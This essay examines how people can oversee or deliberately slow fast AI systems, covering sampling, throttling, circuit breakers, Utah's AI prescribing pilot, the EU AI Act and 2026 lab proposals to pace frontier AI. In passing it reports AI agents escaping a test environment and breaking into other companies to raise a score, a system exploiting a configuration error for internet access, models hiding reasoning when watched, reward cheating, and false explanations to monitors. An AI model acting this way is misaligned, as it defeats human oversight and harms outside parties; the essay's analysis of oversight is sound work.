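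A widely cited study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fits the prediction, but an ordinary slump in hiring could also explain it. Gan found no sign that jobs that mainly involve producing work, rather than judging it, started to do worse after 2022. A test comparing younger workers with older ones found nothing either. Even if the theory is right, the shortage of experienced checkers would appear only when the juniors missing today would have become senior, so nobody can test that part yet.

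### Checks that can keep up

People still hold back much of what machines produce. In software, releases have risen far less than the amount of code, and some maintainers who receive too many contributions have stopped taking them from strangers rather than accept work unread. There are also good reasons to think checking can keep pace in some fields.

Mathematics is the clearest case. Lean could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mechanically, so *m* in Gan's formula was close to 1. People still had to make sure the statement Lean had checked was the one they cared about, but that work doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use results like this without understanding how the machine found them. They contrast them with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone had discovered its long-term effects. Sumner's rewrite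 of Bun, which had a large but imperfect set of tests, falls between these cases.

Where no such test exists, people can check a sample. If 1% of a batch is faulty, a random sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty piece. This holds whether the batch has ten thousand pieces or ten million, so the checkers' work need not grow with output. Sampling suits work in which faults are fairly common and each does little harm, such as product descriptions for a shop. It does not protect against a single disastrous error. If one piece in a batch of a million would bring down a bank's payment system, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

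Sampling also depends on the checkers' attention. A reviewer who notices only one fault in seven, as the testers did, would need to check about 2,100 pieces to have the same chance of finding one. Checking that many would probably make the reviewer even less attentive. Examining a small sample properly may therefore protect people better than requiring a person to approve everything.

Liability gives firms a reason to wait for checks. In the example of the $30 check, a court that made the firm pay for half of the damage would raise its expected loss to $50 and make checking worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, finance and defence. Some laws also require human oversight. Liability is a weaker incentive when harm takes years to appear, is spread thinly over many people, or would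 cost more than the firm could pay.

A firm must also foresee the danger. Knight Capital had a strong financial reason to check the installation of its new software, because it would bear any loss itself, but it had no rule requiring a second technician to review the work.

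## When and how would people slow a capable machine on purpose?

A rule that makes a machine wait reduces its owner's output every day but prevents harm only occasionally. People therefore need a good reason to adopt such a rule, and a better one to keep it when customers become impatient.

Sometimes a machine's extra output has no use. The owner of the chair workshop could run the new saw at the assemblers' pace and still sell as many chairs. Nobody has to enforce this kind of slowdown, because it saves the owner money.

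Liability can also make it more profitable to run a machine slowly. Suppose each action earns the owner $10 but has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a $20,000 claim. The owner then loses $10 per action on average. If a $5 check on each action prevents the claims, the owner earns $5 per action instead. At 60 checked actions an hour, the owner makes $300 an hour, compared with a loss of $60,000 an hour at 6,000 unchecked actions.

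Supervisors have to keep up as well, since they can't correct what they haven't noticed. The open-source maintainers who stopped taking code from strangers did so to keep up with reading what was submitted.

People who never chose to use a capable machine may still need time to adapt to it. Once an AI model can find security flaws, software companies have to repair them and hospitals have to install the repairs. Scientific American reported that Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the public because it was too good at finding such flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more generally that companies might have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

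Finally, a race to be fastest can waste money. If two trading firms each spend $100 million to be a thousandth of a second ahead of the other, they may end up level and a combined $200 million poorer. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a 2010 private investment of $300 million in a cable between Chicago and New York that saved traders a few milliseconds.

### One reviewer and 6,000 decisions an hour

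Suppose an AI agent makes 6,000 decisions an hour and its reviewer can properly check 60, spotting every fault in those she checks. Suppose also that 1% of the agent's decisions are faulty and 0.8% are irreversible, the latter being the share Anthropic estimated for its business customers' agents. The owner could slow the agent to 60 decisions an hour, let it run at full speed while the reviewer checks a random 1%, or hold only the irreversible decisions for approval.

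| Over an eight-hour day | Decisions made | Faults caught | Faults that take effect | Irreversible faults that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle to 60 an hour | 480 | About 5 | None | None |
| Check 1% at random | 48,000 | About 5 | About 475 | About 4 |
| Hold irreversible decisions | 48,000 | About 4 | About 476 | None |

Throttling stops every fault but gives up 99% of the work. That may be right when a single mistake could kill someone, but for most work it sacrifices a lot of output to prevent mistakes that somebody could have corrected the next morning.

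Random checks stop very few faults, but they show how common faults are. The reviewer normally finds a fault about every 100 minutes. If the fault rate jumps to 10%, she finds one about every ten minutes and can stop the agent within the hour. By then it may have made several hundred faulty decisions, so random checks work only if people can undo those decisions.

Holding the irreversible decisions for review looks best here. They arrive at 48 an hour, and under the simple queue model each takes about five minutes to get through review. The reviewer also has time to check 12 of the other decisions an hour at random, which gives much of the benefit of sampling.

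The result depends heavily on the 0.8%, though. At 1.1%, 66 decisions an hour would need approval and the queue would grow by six every hour, so the owner would have to slow the agent after all. The sorting software also has to identify the irreversible decisions. If it misses one in ten, about 38 a day go ahead without approval, and roughly two per working week are faulty.

A real reviewer would also miss faults, especially when she has to approve one decision a minute and 99 in 100 are fine. If approval fatigue left her catching one fault in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the throttled agent would still carry out about four faulty decisions a day. The owner would lose nearly all the agent's output, and the reviewer would prevent less than one fault a day among the remaining decisions.

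### Slowing actions and slowing thought

Limiting an agent to one decision a minute does not limit how fast it thinks. If it produces 100 words of reasoning a second, it can write 6,000 words between approvals. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes to read them.

The extra thinking time lets a well-behaved agent compare more options and make better decisions. But an agent pursuing something its reviewer would reject also gets that time, and could use it to break a forbidden plan into requests that each look harmless, such as opening an account on Monday and asking for permission to make payments from it on Thursday. Vinge's prisoner had the same advantage over the slow-thinking guards. A limit on actions still reduces the damage the agent can do per hour, but it does little to help the reviewer understand what the agent is doing.

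People could also slow the agent's thinking, by giving it less computing power or by limiting its reasoning to human reading speed. In this example that means running it at one twenty-fourth of its speed. Reading the reasoning helps only if it is an accurate record, which is doubtful. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

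AI companies face the same choice on a larger scale. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that withholds a model limits its effect on the world but can still use it to design the next one, as Anthropic has done.

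### Brakes on stock markets

Stock exchanges already slow machines on purpose. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A 15-minute halt gives traders time to check the news and telephone clients, whereas the five-second halt in the 2010 crash was only long enough for orders to rebalance.

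A badly set circuit breaker can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market shut. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

IEX, an American stock exchange, uses a much shorter delay. It sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which holds them up for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Some orders on IEX follow prices on other exchanges, and IEX needs a moment to update these orders when those prices change. Without the delay, a faster trader could buy at the old price first. The delay protects slower participants from faster machines, but it doesn't improve human supervision, because a person takes about 700 times as long to react.

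In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a more thorough change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so whoever is first wins, even by a billionth of a second. Using exchange records, they show that prices which move together over periods a person can follow stop doing so over the shortest periods. In those moments, a trader can profit just by reacting first to a price change elsewhere.

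Under Cramton, Budish and Shim's plan, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then hold an auction. All trades in the auction would take place at the one price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. They suggested an interval of one second in 2013 and gave a tenth of a second as their example in the version published in 2015.

In a continuous market, a trader who learns of each price change a tenth of a millisecond before everyone else can always act on it first. If the market instead holds an auction every tenth of a second, the head start matters only when the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, everyone can respond before the auction, so traders have to compete by offering better prices, and a cable that saves a few milliseconds is worth much less.

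In a letter to the CFTC, the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching would probably make markets less prone to small flash crashes, because continuous trading assumes that computers are infinitely fast, and they aren't. Defenders of high-speed trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and buyers and sellers easier to find. Exchanges have been slow to adopt batching as their main way of trading, and Taiwan's switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020.

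### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne medicines without a doctor writing the prescription. Its review rules loosen in stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes them:

| Patients | What a physician checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
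| Next 400 | Every prescription, once a week after the AI has sent it |
| After 500 | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes more frequent reviews in the later stages, first daily and then weekly. On either account, only the first stage slows the system, because from the 101st patient on, the patient may already have begun treatment by the time a doctor finds a mistake.

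That can be reasonable because the treatments are mild. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It cannot treat severe acne or pregnant patients, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours.

The pilot has too few patients to support more than modest conclusions about safety. If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without one, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This is low enough for a cream that may cause peeling, but not for a drug that may cause birth defects, such as the acne pill isotretinoin, which the pilot excludes.

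Waiting for a doctor also has drawbacks. By Nolla's figures, a patient in Utah waits 61 days on average to see a dermatologist, 11 counties have no dermatologist, and only about a tenth of people with active acne ever see one. Many patients would therefore get no prescription if a machine didn't write it. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, nevertheless thinks AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors.

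Utah had to set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. Its medical licensing board had protested that nobody consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which another company's AI renewed existing prescriptions. This time Nolla met the board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies in the state's programme need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. This is a better safeguard than a patient count alone, because somebody has to look at the results first.

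### Legal duties of oversight

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets into a school. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it misbehaves, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it.

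Article 14 sets no speed limit. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk. Only systems that identify people remotely, by features such as their faces, need two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A hiring system could therefore make 6,000 decisions an hour if its owner could show that the people in charge could actually supervise it. Regulators and courts will have to settle questions such as whether one reviewer could do that with a stop button and 60 checks an hour.

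The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Gardhouse and her co-authors doubt that the rules suit AI agents, because many agents will not count as high-risk and the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems meant to work without people. They describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The loss came from many small decisions, so a supervisor with a stop button might have let each sale pass.

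Other laws provide for checks on automated systems, by a person or by software. Since 2018 European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine. The American rule that Knight Capital broke requires software to block orders beyond a set limit.

### Braking alone

Circuit breakers can last in a competitive market because they apply to every trader at once, but a company that slows only its own machine has no protection from faster rivals. In July, Axios compared the position of AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it.

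In a simple game, two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Each scores 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever its rival does, a company scores one point more by racing, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. With a two-point penalty for racing, each company would score more by slowing down, even if the other raced.

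In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. 80,000 Hours also reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the system was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

Companies have still slowed down on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial because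 American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. On METR's latest trend, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. One day's share price is weak evidence, but a company that slows down alone may lose less than assumed in the scores above, at least if the delay is short. Earlier in the year, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Two companies have since accepted delays of weeks, but neither has shown that it would accept a delay of a year.

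### The dispute over slowing together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to regulate AI's pace. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test.

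In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, because AI was now speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an arrangement with authoritarian governments.

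Agreements of the second kind may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust cases might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators in, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

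Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Much of their case comes from the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

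The case may depend on whether those statements amount to an agreement. A company may generally copy a rival's public decision on its own, but it may not promise to slow down if the rival does. Altman's position is safer if each company decides separately, though the companies then face the prisoner's dilemma again. The subscribers accept that AI needs to slow for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they object to companies settling the matter privately, but not to companies asking the government for rules.

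The US government showed little interest at first. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that the proposal's backers had written the rules before inviting anyone to join, and that a plan without China was not global.

Meanwhile, concern grew inside the companies. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Two of their worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that models trained with rewards learn to cheat to get them, and that the most advanced models sometimes give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted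 training to stop.

The employees are anonymous sources, not a survey sample, but they have seen models that outsiders cannot examine. They also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The escapes from OpenAI's tests support that, since those agents did their damage before any customer had used them.

### Proposals for a legal speed limit

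Both companies published plans on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would let regulators block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, though safety work could continue during the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which Amodei admits is much weaker.

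A fixed wait slows fast development more than slow development. If companies take six months to build each generation of models, a wait of 75 days lengthens the cycle to eight and a half months and cuts the pace by about 29%. If AI shortened the building time to one month, the same wait would make the cycle three and a half months and cut the pace by about 71%. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older models. But the wait is measured in human time, so evaluators would have the same number of weeks however fast the machines became.

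OpenAI's plan would limit how far AI may surpass people, with the limit rising as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The plan relies on standards agreed among companies but does not specify who would verify them or what would happen to a company that broke them. It therefore seems more exposed than Amodei's plan to antitrust law and cheating.

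Amodei's plan has weaknesses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the principles but expects companies to find ways to satisfy audits and risk reports without becoming safer. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei now writes that states should be free to go further than a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar considers a slowdown alone inadequate and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control.

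### What delay costs

Delay can lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. If AI leads to cures, slowing it by a year could mean that some patients die who would have lived, although a drug may be delayed by less than a year because it must also spend years in trials. Existing models would remain available during a pause on new ones, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could still transform medicine and science. This reduces the harm a pause could do but doesn't eliminate it.

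As a rough calculation, suppose the benefits of AI would last a century if all went well. A year's delay would give up about a hundredth of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than about one percentage point. People who expect AI to be catastrophic think a year could lower that chance by far more, while people who see no such danger think it could not lower it at all. The calculation also treats a year's delay as the same loss for everyone, although a patient with six months to live could lose much more than others.

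Slowing only some machines can create new dangers, since thieves won't slow theirs. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay in America could erase the lead unless export controls slowed China too.

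Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures for a different reason. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, policies designed to control a superintelligence would make AI's ordinary problems, such as inequality, much worse. They would rather make society resilient enough to withstand misuse and accidents at whatever pace AI develops. But resilience takes time to build, and Altman hoped a slower pace would provide that time.

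The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes an extra year or two spent on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. While it delays training its next model by six weeks, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

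Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing to slow down before deciding whether to do it. Evaluators need access, regulators need trained staff, and governments need ways to check that a rival has stopped. These preparations take time, and fairly little would be lost if the danger proved exaggerated. The employees who signed the July letter asked for much the same thing, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.
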